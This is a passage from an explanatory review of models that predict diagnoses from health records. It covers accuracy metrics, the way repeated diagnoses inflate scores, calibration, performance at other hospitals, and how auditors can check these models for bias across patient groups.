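Separate answers can also contradict each other. A disease cannot be less likely within two years than within one. Rollouts always satisfy this rule, because a simulated future that contains the disease in the first year also contains it in the first two. EveryQuery's probabilities rose with the length of the window for 98.5% of patient and code pairs on MIMIC-IV, but for only 87.5% on NWICU. Its question format also can't express every question a user might have.

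### Uneven records and separate hospitals

Next-event training usually joins all patients' records into one long stream and cuts it into windows of equal length. A window can therefore contain several patients, and people with long records provide most of the training data. In *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*, Placidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead choose a patient first and then a window from that patient's record. The probability of choosing patient i is proportional to Wᵢ^α, where Wᵢ is the patient's number of possible windows. A patient with 100 times as many windows as another is chosen equally often with α = 0, about 16 times as often with α = 0.6, and 100 times as often with α = 1.

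Placidi and colleagues trained models on two versions of MIMIC-IV and tested them by simulating patients' future events. With α = 0.6, the average AUROC over four tasks rose from 0.834 to 0.842 on one version and from 0.816 to 0.825 on the other. They chose this value because it did best on two of the four tasks. On those two tasks, scores varied irregularly between 0.774 and 0.792 as α increased, and the standard method scored 0.787, so the gain there could be due to chance. The gain in predicting death in hospital, which they did not use to choose α, was larger, at about 0.02 on both versions.

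Hospitals may also want to train on each other's data without sharing records. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the parameters to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tried this with 122,251 intensive care stays from three health systems in Chicago and Boston. Experts had first converted all three datasets to a common format. The researchers predicted 12 outcomes with simple classifiers on top of the trained models and did not use rollouts.

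| Training data (one pass) | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each hospital's own records | 0.787 |
| All records pooled in one place | 0.800 |
| Federated, ten rounds | 0.781 |

Federated training performed almost as well as pooling records but did not beat training on a hospital's own records. Even pooling helped only a little. The shared model was most useful to hospitals with little data, and local models generally caught up after several thousand examples. Next-event models transferred well between hospitals. With five passes through the data, their average AUROC fell by 0.025 when Burkhart and colleagues moved them to a hospital they had not been trained on, compared with 0.079 for decision trees.

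### A whole visit or one event at a time

Next-event models have to put the codes of a visit in some order. Comet's developers arrange diagnoses from the same day at random. Even if the model could predict all four codes of a visit with certainty, it could give each only a 25% chance of coming first. The random order adds 3.2 to the loss for that visit, which training cannot remove. Rollouts still work because once the program has drawn one of the codes, the model can predict the other three. Delphi-2M doesn't use events with the same date to predict one another, and instead predicts all of them from the last earlier event. RAVEN avoids the problem by scoring every code separately.

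Separate scores also fail to capture how codes depend on each other. Suppose a hospital records the same condition under either of two codes, each half the time and never both. RAVEN would correctly give each code a probability of 0.5, but these scores don't show that exactly one of the two will appear. In a rollout, drawing one code makes the other very unlikely, so the simulated visit is realistic.

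Errors can also build up over a rollout because the model is trained on real records, but during a simulation its input includes its own output. An implausible early event can lead to histories unlike any in the training data, where predictions are less reliable. Evidence on how much this matters is limited. Comet's simulations closely matched the actual share of patients with each diagnosis over one year, and Delphi-2M's closely matched actual disease rates ten to fifteen years ahead. Both comparisons average over many people, so they would miss errors that cancel out between patients. RAVEN avoids this problem by forecasting in one step, but it leaves out everything that might happen before the date the user supplies.

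Simulation can answer more kinds of questions than a list of next-visit scores, because simulated futures include the order of events, the number of admissions and the length of each stay. It can also predict a whole visit. Given the type of visit, the department and the patient's complaint, Comet generated 20 versions of the visit, and together these predicted its diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures better than copying codes from the patient's past. The paper did not compare Comet with a model trained for next-visit prediction, which would not normally be given the reason for the visit.

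Simulating future events takes far more computation than scoring them directly. RAVEN scores its entire vocabulary in one pass, while 20 rollouts of several hundred events each take thousands of passes. A next-event model with 64 rollouts per visit would generate about 7.7 million futures for the 120,714 visits to predict in the FairLens data.

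## Measuring accuracy when most diagnoses repeat

Many of the codes at a typical visit repeat codes from the patient's earlier visits, so a next-visit model can score well by copying the earlier codes. How much copying adds to a published score depends on the measure, the type of visit and which patients the researchers exclude from the test.

### Recall, ranking and calibration

Recall@k is a common measure for whole visits. The model ranks all codes by probability, and

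recall@k = (true codes among the k highest-ranked) / (all true codes at the visit)

For the invented patient's third admission, a model gave scores of 0.85 to hypertension, 0.8 to diabetes and 0.7 to heart failure, all already on record, and 0.3 to chronic kidney disease. If clinicians then record all four, the model's recall@3 is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall@4 is 100%. A program that only repeats the patient's earlier codes also has a recall of 75%, but it misses chronic kidney disease, the only new diagnosis.

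Precision@k divides the same hits by k instead. The number of true codes in a visit limits how high both measures can go. With four true codes, precision@10 cannot exceed 40%, and with 20 true codes, recall@10 cannot exceed 50%. *Predictive Modeling with Temporal Graphical Representation on Electronic Health Records* (2024) removes the limit on precision by dividing by k or by the number of true codes, whichever is smaller. "Precision" can therefore mean different things in different papers. For the four-code visit, this version of precision@10 equals recall@10.

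AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a model ranks patients for one disease. For example, a model might score six patients, two of whom later develop heart failure. It gives those two 0.9 and 0.4, and the other four 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are eight ways to pair a patient who developed heart failure with one who did not. In seven of them, the patient who developed it has the higher score, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each true case. The two cases rank first and third, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the AUPRC is 0.83.

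If there were ten times as many healthy patients with the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the second case would be in twelfth place and the AUPRC would fall to 0.58. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 for any disease, but their AUPRC is roughly the share of patients who have the disease. An AUPRC of 0.08 is therefore poor for a disease that affects 8% of patients and quite good for one that affects 1%.

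Repeat events raise AUROC as well as recall. If 80% of the heart failure codes in a test are repeats, the model might rank those with an AUROC of 0.98 and the remaining 20%, which are first onsets, with an AUROC of 0.70 against the same healthy patients. The overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.92, and a reader could learn almost nothing from that published figure about how well the model predicts first onsets.

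These measures depend only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score leaves them unchanged. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are correct. If 200 patients have a score of 0.3 and 20 of them develop the disease, the gap between the score and the observed rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If another 800 patients have a score of 0.02 and 16 develop it, their gap is zero. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of patients, here 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04.

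The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It looks excellent for any rare disease. If 1% of patients develop a disease, a model that gives everyone a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.01. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with one that gives every patient the average risk:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the model) / (Brier score of the average risk)

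The all-zero model has a skill of about −0.01, slightly worse than knowing only how common the disease is.

### How much copying can reach

Choi and colleagues compared Doctor AI with two copying rules. One predicts that the codes from the patient's last visit will repeat, and the other predicts the codes that the patient has had most often so far. They also used the codes from up to five recent visits to train a logistic regression and a small neural network without a running memory. The table gives the recall for diagnoses on the test patients, in percent. The Doctor AI row shows the best of four versions.

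| Method | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of the last visit | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Patient's most frequent codes | 56.6 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Logistic regression | 43.2 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Small neural network | 46.7 | 57.4 | 64.0 |
| Doctor AI | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.6 |

The paper reports a single score for the last-visit rule, presumably because a primary care visit rarely has more than ten diagnoses to copy. That score is less than half of Doctor AI's recall@10. The frequency rule's recall is 88% of Doctor AI's at 10 codes, 91% at 20 and 90% at 30. The rule can list only codes that the patient has already had, so its recall@30 implies that, on average, at least 72% of the diagnoses at a visit were repeats.

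Doctor AI found about 8 percentage points more of the diagnoses than the frequency rule did. That gain is equivalent to finding 18% of the diagnoses the rule missed at k = 10, and 28% at k = 30. Some of it may come from repeats, for example if the network ranked an old but persistent condition above a frequent one that had cleared up. The network's advantage was larger for drugs at k = 30, where it found 85.5% and the frequency rule found 70.1%.

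Doctor AI's recall@10 was 8 points higher than the frequency rule's and 21 points higher than logistic regression's, so comparing it with logistic regression alone would have made the improvement look much larger. Logistic regression probably did worse than the frequency rule because it used only recent visits, while the rule counted the whole history.

Choi and colleagues also followed 5,800 test patients who had more than 100 visits each and found that recall rose as the histories became longer. They suggest that the network may estimate a patient's condition better from a longer record, or that the condition may stabilise and become easier to predict. In the second case, the model has more repeated diagnoses to copy at later visits but is no more skilful. Recall over all diagnoses would rise in either case, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

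### Scoring new diagnoses separately

The EviCare study shows how much it matters to separate new diagnoses from repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues scored the same models on all the CCS categories at the next visit, then on only those the patient had never had before. On average, 6.15 of the 12.08 categories at a MIMIC-III visit were new, as were 4.82 of the 11.30 at a MIMIC-IV visit. The table gives precision@10 in percent on MIMIC-III, with the trained models limited to 5% of the training data.

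| Model | All diagnoses | New diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, a language model, with a prompt alone | 47.0 | 2.8 |
| RETAIN, a recurrent network | 38.7 | 16.4 |
| EviCare, best version | 51.7 | 24.4 |

The prompted language model did better than RETAIN when all diagnoses were counted, but RETAIN was about six times as precise on new diagnoses. A hospital that chose between them on the overall score would pick the language model, which mostly repeats what is already in the record. Precision in this study rises between k = 10 and k = 20 for every model, which ordinary precision seldom does, so the figures probably use the version of precision without a ceiling.

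*High-Throughput Machine Learning from Electronic Health Records* (2019) compared AUROC across many diagnoses with and without test patients who had already received the diagnosis. Including those patients gave more optimistic results, and the paper recommends scoring only new diagnoses to get a conservative estimate. The Stanford office-visit classifiers and BEHRT were tested in the same two ways and did much worse on first onsets.

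Scores from 2026 look lower than Doctor AI's, mainly because the task is harder. Zhang and colleagues, who built compact disease tokens for a language model, reached a recall@30 of 46.0% on MIMIC-III and 46.5% on MIMIC-IV, compared with 40.1% and 38.9% for RETAIN. Doctor AI predicted from 1,183 broad diagnosis categories for visits with about three codes each, while these models predict from a much longer list of ICD diagnoses for hospital admissions with many more codes.

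Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research*, combined a model trained on records with GPT-5 and searches of the medical literature. Their system reached a recall@10 of 25.2% on MIMIC-III and 39.4% on MIMIC-IV, but the MIMIC-IV figure needs caution. Precision and recall at the same k count the same hits, so one can serve as a check on the other. On MIMIC-IV, the full system's precision@10 was 33.5%, compared with 29.2% for its first stage alone, or about 0.4 more hits per patient. Its recall@10 was almost twice as high, 39.4% compared with 20.8%. So few extra hits could add that much recall only if nearly all of them belonged to patients with only two or three codes to predict. More likely, the two sets of results cover different patients or use different calculations.

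### RAVEN's first-onset tests

Leaving out patients who already have the code does not fully solve the problem, because a first code often comes well after the disease began. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared diagnosis codes with blood tests that participants took when they enrolled in a study. Of those first coded for diabetes within a year of enrolling, 48% already had a blood sugar measure (HbA1c) in the diabetic range at enrolment, and another 26% were just below it. Of those first coded two to five years after enrolling, 13% were already in the diabetic range at enrolment. A model that predicts codes for the coming year is therefore often predicting when a doctor will notice a disease the patient already has.

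Gao and colleagues designed RAVEN's main tests to address both problems. In each test case, or window, the model receives one year of a patient's visits and predicts whether the first code for a disease will appear within two or five years. They removed every window in which the patient already had the disease. They also removed windows in which the first code appeared within a year of the prediction, since doctors might already have been investigating. The "two-year" test therefore covers only the second year, and the "five-year" test years two to five.

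Gao and colleagues tested seven diseases: dementia, knee osteoarthritis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), heart failure, heart attack, pancreatic cancer and prostate cancer. They compared RAVEN with three models that simulate the future with 64 rollouts per window. One is an ordinary next-token model, one has a training loss that accepts the codes of a visit in any order, and one also generates the time between visits. They also compared it with a BERT-style model that they pretrained on the same patients, then fine-tuned separately for each disease and period. The table gives averages over the seven diseases.

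| Model | AUROC, 2 years | AUROC, 5 years | AUPRC, 2 years | AUPRC, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | 0.780 | 0.752 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.046 | 0.136 |
| Rollouts, next token | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| Rollouts, any order | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Rollouts, time and events | 0.626 | 0.639 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| MedGemma, prompt only | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.021 | 0.070 |

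RAVEN was clearly better than the rollout models, and more rollouts would not have changed this. Gao and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 4 to 256 for five diseases over five years. The gains levelled off at 32 to 64 rollouts, and no rollout model matched RAVEN on any of the five diseases. They did not try the SCOPE and REACH estimators, which might have helped with rare diseases. For pancreatic cancer, all three rollout models were at chance level.

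RAVEN and BERT are much closer in accuracy than their average AUROCs at two years suggest. BERT had the higher AUROC for four of the seven diseases at two years and five of the seven at five years, and it had the higher average AUPRC in both tests. RAVEN's lead in average AUROC at two years depends on pancreatic cancer, where it scored 0.693 and BERT scored 0.607. Pancreatic cancer had only 143 positive windows out of 283,814, from 103 patients, but it counts as much in the average as knee osteoarthritis, which had 5,808. Without pancreatic cancer, both models average 0.794. RAVEN's advantage is that it matched BERT without separate training for each disease.

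An AUROC of 0.78 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a model using only age and sex would score. Gao and colleagues trained simple models (logistic regression and decision trees) on age, sex, race, ethnicity and counts of earlier codes and visits. They then repeated the test on only the patients at real risk, such as men for prostate cancer and people aged 65 or over for dementia. RAVEN had the highest AUROC in all 12 of these restricted tests. For heart failure within two years, its AUROC fell from 0.857 among all patients to 0.810 among those aged 45 or over, where the best simple model reached 0.739.

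The results are less even within narrower age and sex groups. RAVEN's AUROC for prostate cancer within two years was 0.910 among all patients, about half of whom are women. It was 0.651 among men aged 40 to 60, 0.592 among men in their sixties, and 0.542 among men in their seventies, where logistic regression did slightly better. Most of the 0.910 therefore reflects RAVEN's ability to tell older men from everyone else. For heart failure, RAVEN was ahead in all 16 combinations of age, sex and period, by a median of 0.113. Across all diseases, it was ahead in 73 of the 88 combinations with enough cases.

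A clinic would also want to know how many patients a nurse would have to call. In the two-year test, flagging the 5% of windows with the highest heart failure scores would produce about 13,000 alerts. These would catch 37% of the cases, and about one alert in twelve would be true. Of the 100 windows with the highest scores, 27 were true cases, compared with 1.1% of all windows. For pancreatic cancer, flagging the top 5% would catch 18% of the cases, but only about one alert in 550 would be true.

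### The on-time ratio and the cost of down-weighting repeats

Gao and colleagues introduced the on-time ratio because AUROC does not show whether a warning comes before the diagnosis. The ratio measures how often the first alert for a patient comes no later than the first recorded code. For each disease, they chose the alert threshold that gave the highest F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on separate validation patients.

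Their paper defines the denominator in two ways. Suppose 100 patients develop heart failure after their first visit, and the model flags 80 of them at some point, 30 of them in time. The main text divides by the patients the model flagged, giving 30/80, or 37.5%. The methods section divides by all 100, giving 30%. Either way, a model that flags every patient at the first opportunity scores 100%, so the ratio is useful only alongside a measure of false alarms.

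RAVEN's training uses a factor, λ, to reduce the weight of repeats, with 1 meaning no reduction. When Gao and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.25, the on-time ratio nearly doubled for heart attacks and also rose for knee osteoarthritis, heart failure and COPD. However, AUPRC across all events, including repeats, fell.

The weighting had much less effect on the prediction of first onsets, measured by the average AUROC over the seven diseases:

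| λ | AUROC, 2 years | AUROC, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reduction) | 0.772 | 0.751 |
| 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.748 |

At two years, λ = 0.5 raised the AUROC for dementia, knee osteoarthritis and heart attack by about 0.02 each and barely changed it for heart failure and COPD. At five years, λ = 0.25 lowered the AUROC for pancreatic cancer by 0.046, though only 39 patients in the test developed that disease.

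The on-time ratio probably improved so much more than the AUROC because of the threshold. Without the weighting, repeats score far above first onsets, so the best threshold for all events is high, and many patients cross it only after they have the diagnosis. The weighting lowers the scores of repeats and therefore the threshold, so more patients cross it before the diagnosis. A hospital could get some of this benefit from an ordinary model by choosing the threshold using only first onsets.

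### Probabilities and time horizons

RAVEN's raw scores rank patients well but are poor estimates of probability. For dementia at two years, the expected calibration error was 0.0075, equal to the share of windows followed by dementia. A model that scored everyone near zero would have the same error. For prostate cancer at five years, the error was larger than the disease's frequency, so at least some scores were too high.

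The way Gao and colleagues combine codes probably explains many of the low scores. A condition such as heart failure or dementia covers many codes (about 50 diagnosis and drug codes for dementia), and they add up the log-odds of all of them before converting the total into a score. Two codes with a probability of 2% each then get a combined score of 0.04%, although the chance that at least one appears cannot be below 2%.

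Platt scaling can correct such scores. It replaces each raw score s with

p = σ(a s + b)

where σ is the function in Doctor AI's gates, and a and b are two numbers fitted to the outcomes of separate patients. If a is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Gao and colleagues fitted it on the validation patients and measured the results on the test patients.

| Average over seven diseases | Raw scores | After Platt scaling |
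|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, 2 years | 0.0132 | 0.00085 |
| Calibration error, 5 years | 0.0452 | 0.00318 |
| Brier skill, 2 years | −0.152 | 0.015 |
| Brier skill, 5 years | −0.074 | 0.038 |

The raw scores were worse than giving every patient the average risk. The corrected scores were better by only 1.5% at two years and 3.8% at five. Isotonic regression gave similar improvements but slightly lowered the AUROC for dementia, because it gives some patients with different raw scores the same probability. Both corrections need the outcomes of several thousand patients, so a hospital can use RAVEN to rank patients immediately but needs its own past records before it can give a patient a percentage risk.

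RAVEN's scores for different periods can also contradict each other, as EveryQuery's did. Gao and colleagues asked for scores at one, two, three, four and five years and checked whether they rose or stayed level at each step, as a cumulative risk must. Across the seven diseases, the share of windows that passed ranged from 20% for prostate cancer to 47% for heart failure. The score fell at between 16% and 33% of the individual steps.

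This happens because RAVEN learns which codes appear at a visit on a given date, not which codes will have appeared by then. A visit in three years can be less likely to include a heart attack code than a visit in two. The averages over all patients generally rose at longer horizons for several diseases, but the figure for one patient at one horizon is a ranking score, not a cumulative risk.

### Results at other hospitals

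Hospitals rarely have a published score from patients like their own, partly because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, a vocabulary built at one institution needs extra work to fit another's records.

The FairLens study includes what looks like a test of Doctor AI in a new hospital. Panigutti and colleagues treat the model as a fictional commercial product, the original results as the manufacturer's claim, and MIMIC-IV as the records of the hospital about to buy it.

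| | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by the developers | 0.643 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| On MIMIC-IV | 0.481 | 0.623 | 0.712 |

Panigutti and colleagues retrained Doctor AI from scratch, so this comparison does not measure how well a trained model transfers to a new dataset. They trained it with the default settings on 29,276 MIMIC-IV patients, about an eighth of the original number, and tested it on another 9,662. They also had it predict CCS categories instead of three-digit ICD-9 codes. Admissions had about 11 codes on average, and even a perfect model could not reach a recall@10 of 100% on those with more than 10. The patients also had far fewer visits than Sutter's, so the model had much less history to learn from or copy.

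Any of these changes could account for the 16-point drop at k = 10. The comparison does show that a reported recall is a poor guide to how the same design will perform on different patients, so the hospital should first measure recall on its own patients. Panigutti and colleagues did not report what recall they would get on MIMIC-IV by predicting each patient's most frequent codes. Without that figure, it is unclear whether a recall of 0.481 means the network learned a good deal about these patients or little more than to copy their frequent codes.

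Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of 6,739 Stanford patients, without retraining the model, so the test measures how well it transfers. They could use only about 25% of the data rows, mainly because RAVEN has no tokens for vital signs such as blood pressure. They matched 92% of the medication events but far fewer of the diagnoses. The task was to predict a first diagnosis within a year of leaving hospital, and EHRSHOT requires no gap between the prediction and the diagnosis. The table compares the best of three RAVEN versions with the best of four models that other researchers had trained on Stanford's own outcomes.

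| Disease | RAVEN, AUROC (95% interval) | Best model trained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.705 (0.653–0.757) | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 (0.661–0.872) | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 (0.523–0.777) | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 (0.694–0.865) | 0.885 |

The best model trained at Stanford did better than RAVEN on all six diseases in the benchmark. The gap was small for hypertension and lupus and large for the other two diseases in the table. Only 20 test patients developed lupus and 21 developed coeliac disease, so the intervals for these diseases are wide, and the one for coeliac disease almost reaches 0.5, the score expected by chance. Choosing the best RAVEN version for each disease also slightly overstates its performance, because a hospital could not know in advance which version to use.

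The versions differ in λ, and the one that did not down-weight repeats did best on four of the six diseases, so the small benefit that Gao and colleagues found in New York did not carry over. Even so, RAVEN beat all four of Stanford's models on hypertension and lupus when they had trained on up to 128 patients with the disease and 128 without it. A hospital might do better with a borrowed model if it has few recorded cases, but would probably do better to train its own if it has many.

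### A checklist for accuracy reports

A hospital can ask for the following before it relies on a published or declared accuracy figure:

- The list of codes the model predicts, the average number of true codes per visit, and the exact formula for each measure, including what it divides by and whether it averages over visits, patients or diseases.
- Recall at several values of k, next to the recall of two copying rules: the codes of the last visit and the patient's most frequent codes.
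- Separate scores for first onsets and repeat events, with the number of each.
- The patients and time windows that the researchers removed, including any gap between the prediction and the diagnosis, and the period that the test therefore covers.
- AUROC and AUPRC for each disease, with its frequency, the number of patients who developed it, and a confidence interval. Counts of time windows are not enough, because one patient can supply several.
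- The same scores for a simple model of age, sex and past use of care, and results within age bands for each sex.
- The share of cases found and the share of false alarms at a number of alerts that staff could handle.
- Calibration before and after any correction, the patients on whom the researchers fitted that correction, and a check that the risk never falls as the period gets longer.
- Confirmation that the researchers chose settings and thresholds on different patients from those in the final test.
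- Results from at least one other hospital without retraining, with the share of that hospital's codes and data rows that the model could use.

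## What an auditor needs before comparing groups

An auditor can compute any of the measures in the previous section for each patient group and compare the results. The comparison is informative only if the auditor can query the model freely, knows which patients belong to which group, and has outcomes that are equally reliable for every group. Hospitals often do not meet at least one of these conditions. Unreliable outcomes are the hardest problem to notice, because a model's predictions can match faulty records perfectly.

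### Access to the model

The measures an auditor can calculate depend on what the software returns. If it gives a probability for every code, the auditor can calculate recall, AUROC and calibration for each group. If it shows only the ten most probable diagnoses, the auditor can calculate recall@10 but not calibration, and a rare disease may never appear on any patient's list. The vendor also has to allow enough queries, which would be 120,714 for the FairLens data.

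Querying a model can show that it does worse for some group, but rarely why. Panigutti and colleagues note that a hospital generally cannot get the training data, and that bias may come from those data or from the learning process. Suppose a model often misses heart failure in Black women. The training data may have included few of them, the learning process may have given more weight to patterns common in other patients, or doctors at the training hospitals may have missed the same cases. More data on Black women would help if there were too few, but not if their doctors had missed the disease. A hospital buying the model cannot retrain it, but can adjust its outputs, for example by lowering the alert threshold for heart failure, or decide not to buy it.

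The vendor may also have trained the model on the hospital's own patients. If a hospital contributes records to a pool such as Epic's Cosmos, then uses the same records to audit a model trained on that pool, the scores will be too high, because the model was trained on the outcomes used to test it. The auditor can avoid this by using only visits after the last date in the training data, if the vendor discloses that date. Panigutti and colleagues kept training and audit patients separate, but both sets came from the same Boston hospital, so their audit could not test how the model performs where doctors and coders have different habits.

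US hospitals must try to prevent discrimination by their decision-support tools, but will soon have almost no legal right to information about those tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use any of these attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk that they lead to discrimination. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026), the US health department, says the other provisions remain in force. The American College of Radiology has called the department's enforcement plans unclear. Vendors' duty to disclose comes from a separate programme that certifies EHR software. Since January 2025, certified software that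 supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, including its training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes that requirement on 28 December 2026.

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, which can include medical device software, to give hospitals instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors who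 need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive.

For now, most of what a hospital learns about a model depends on its contract with the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and again with every update. For an audit, the most useful of these are the outcome the model learned to predict, the hospitals and years in the training data, and the patient attributes among the inputs. A hospital can also run the model on the same past histories after each update, which would reveal changes the vendor did not announce.

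A log of the model's answers and what staff did with them is also useful. In Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. These figures are public only because the agency kept records and a lawsuit led to their release.

### Missing and wrong group records

Almost every record includes age and sex, but race and ethnicity are often missing. American forms usually record them separately, and "ethnicity" means whether the patient is Hispanic or Latino. Gao and colleagues list an ethnicity for only about 17% of RAVEN's 1.29 million patients, and race is unknown for about 22%. An audit by ethnicity could therefore use only about 219,000 patients. For rare diseases, very few cases would be left. If ethnicity is also available for 17% of the 103 patients who developed pancreatic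 cancer in RAVEN's two-year test, the auditor has about 18 cases to divide between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

Other databases also lack race or ethnicity for many patients. In *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases* (2019), Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues found that it was unknown for 25% of 160 million patients in two large US collections, and for 57% of 2.4 million patients at one New York health system. When patients filled in the information themselves, 86% gave a usable answer, and 66% gave an answer that differed from the hospital's record. Existing entries may therefore also be wrong.

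Missing race entries can distort a group's measured recall as well as shrink the group. Suppose 1,000 patients at a hospital develop heart failure. The hospital has recorded 100 of them as Black and 680 as belonging to other groups, and has no race for the other 220. The model predicted heart failure for 60 of the 100 patients recorded as Black, a recall of 60%. If another 30 Black patients are among the 220, the true recall could be anywhere from 46% (60/130) to 69% (90/130). The lower end is more likely if race tends to be missing for patients who seldom visit, because the model has little history for them.

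Wrong entries tend to hide differences. Suppose a model's recall is 70% for non-Hispanic patients and 50% for Hispanic patients. One in five patients on the Hispanic list is really non-Hispanic, and one in twenty on the non-Hispanic list is really Hispanic. If these errors have nothing to do with how well the model predicts, the auditor will measure

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% for the Hispanic list

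0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69% for the other list

and the gap will look like 15 points instead of 20.

The best remedy is to ask patients, which the New York results suggest would work for most of them. Until then, the auditor can report "unknown" as a separate group, so that nobody mistakes the rest for the whole hospital, and calculate the best and worst cases as in the heart failure example. Researchers also estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and neighbourhood. These estimates are useful for averages over large groups but not for assigning an individual patient to a group, and they are less accurate for some groups, such as Native Americans.

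Structured records rarely include income or education, so Panigutti and colleagues use health insurance as a proxy for socioeconomic status. The proxy is rough because most Americans over 65 have Medicare whatever their income, so comparing patients on Medicare with those on private insurance is largely a comparison of old and young.

### Whether the model receives the attribute

RAVEN's vocabulary includes demographic tokens, so it can make different predictions for two patients with the same diagnoses because of their demographic details alone. An auditor can test for this by running RAVEN twice on the same history with one demographic detail changed. The test measures only the direct effect of that detail, because diagnoses, drugs and the number of visits also carry information about the group. BEHRT, for example, inferred sex from diagnoses.

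Missing entries can influence such a model too. If the vocabulary has a token for "race unknown" and staff mostly leave race blank for people who came in only once, the model may learn to associate the token with short histories and few later diagnoses. It would then predict lower risks for people the hospital simply knows less about.

In the FairLens setting, Doctor AI receives only diagnosis codes, so two patients with identical codes get identical predictions whatever their age, sex, ethnicity or insurance. If it predicts less accurately for one group, either that group's histories are harder to predict from, or the same history tends to be followed by different recorded diagnoses in different groups. A model that isn't given the group attribute cannot learn the second kind of difference, whether it reflects biology or unequal care.

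RAVEN uses protected attributes as inputs and Doctor AI does not, so the Section 1557 duty to identify tools with such inputs covers only RAVEN. The general ban on discrimination applies to both.

### What a diagnosis code records

Before a diagnosis code reaches the record, the patient has to come in, a clinician has to suspect the disease, the clinician has to confirm it and write it in the notes, and a coder has to turn the notes into a code. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time, the hospital records 81% of cases. If each succeeds 84% of the time, it records only 50%. Modest disadvantages at every step can add up to a large difference between groups in the share of cases recorded.

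Researchers measure the accuracy of codes by having trained reviewers read the full charts and compare them with the codes. Quan, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing Validity of ICD-9-CM and ICD-10 Administrative Data*, did this for 32 conditions in 4,008 admissions to four teaching hospitals in Alberta, Canada. Depending on the condition, the ICD-10 codes captured 12.7% to 80.8% of the cases that the reviewers found in the charts, and the charts supported 32% to 100% of the codes. Because most patients do not have any given condition, the hospitals rarely coded one that a patient did not have, and the main error was omission. When coders recorded the same charts in ICD-9-CM, the older revision, they captured significantly more cases of seven conditions and fewer of one.

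Heart failure is among the better-studied conditions. McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues (2014) pooled the available studies in *Validity of Heart Failure Diagnoses in Administrative Databases*. About 75% of patients with heart failure had a diagnosis code for it, and about 97% of patients without the disease had no such code.

Most of these error rates are for a single admission, but a patient with more visits has more chances to get the code. If a hospital records a condition at half of the visits where it is present, independently each time, it will have recorded it for 50% of the patients who have it after one visit, 75% after two and 88% after three. Real visits are not independent, since coders often copy old diagnoses forward, but more visits still make a recorded diagnosis more likely. A group that comes in less often will therefore have fewer recorded diseases even if coders treat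 everyone alike.

Payment incentives can also lead to upcoding, which means recording more severe or more numerous diagnoses than the patient's condition supports because they bring a higher payment. In 2021 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the number of Medicare hospital stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, while the average length of those stays fell. More than half of the stays at that level reached it because of a single diagnosis. Upcoding would produce this pattern, but more thorough documentation may explain part of it.

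Upcoding also differs by insurance, which auditors use to form groups. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated in *Upcoding* that this gave members risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had under traditional Medicare. A model trained on such records will predict more disease for Advantage members, and its predictions will match the later records. Panigutti and colleagues also warn that choosing codes for reimbursement can create bias related to patients' insurance and socioeconomic status.

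### Late and missed diagnoses

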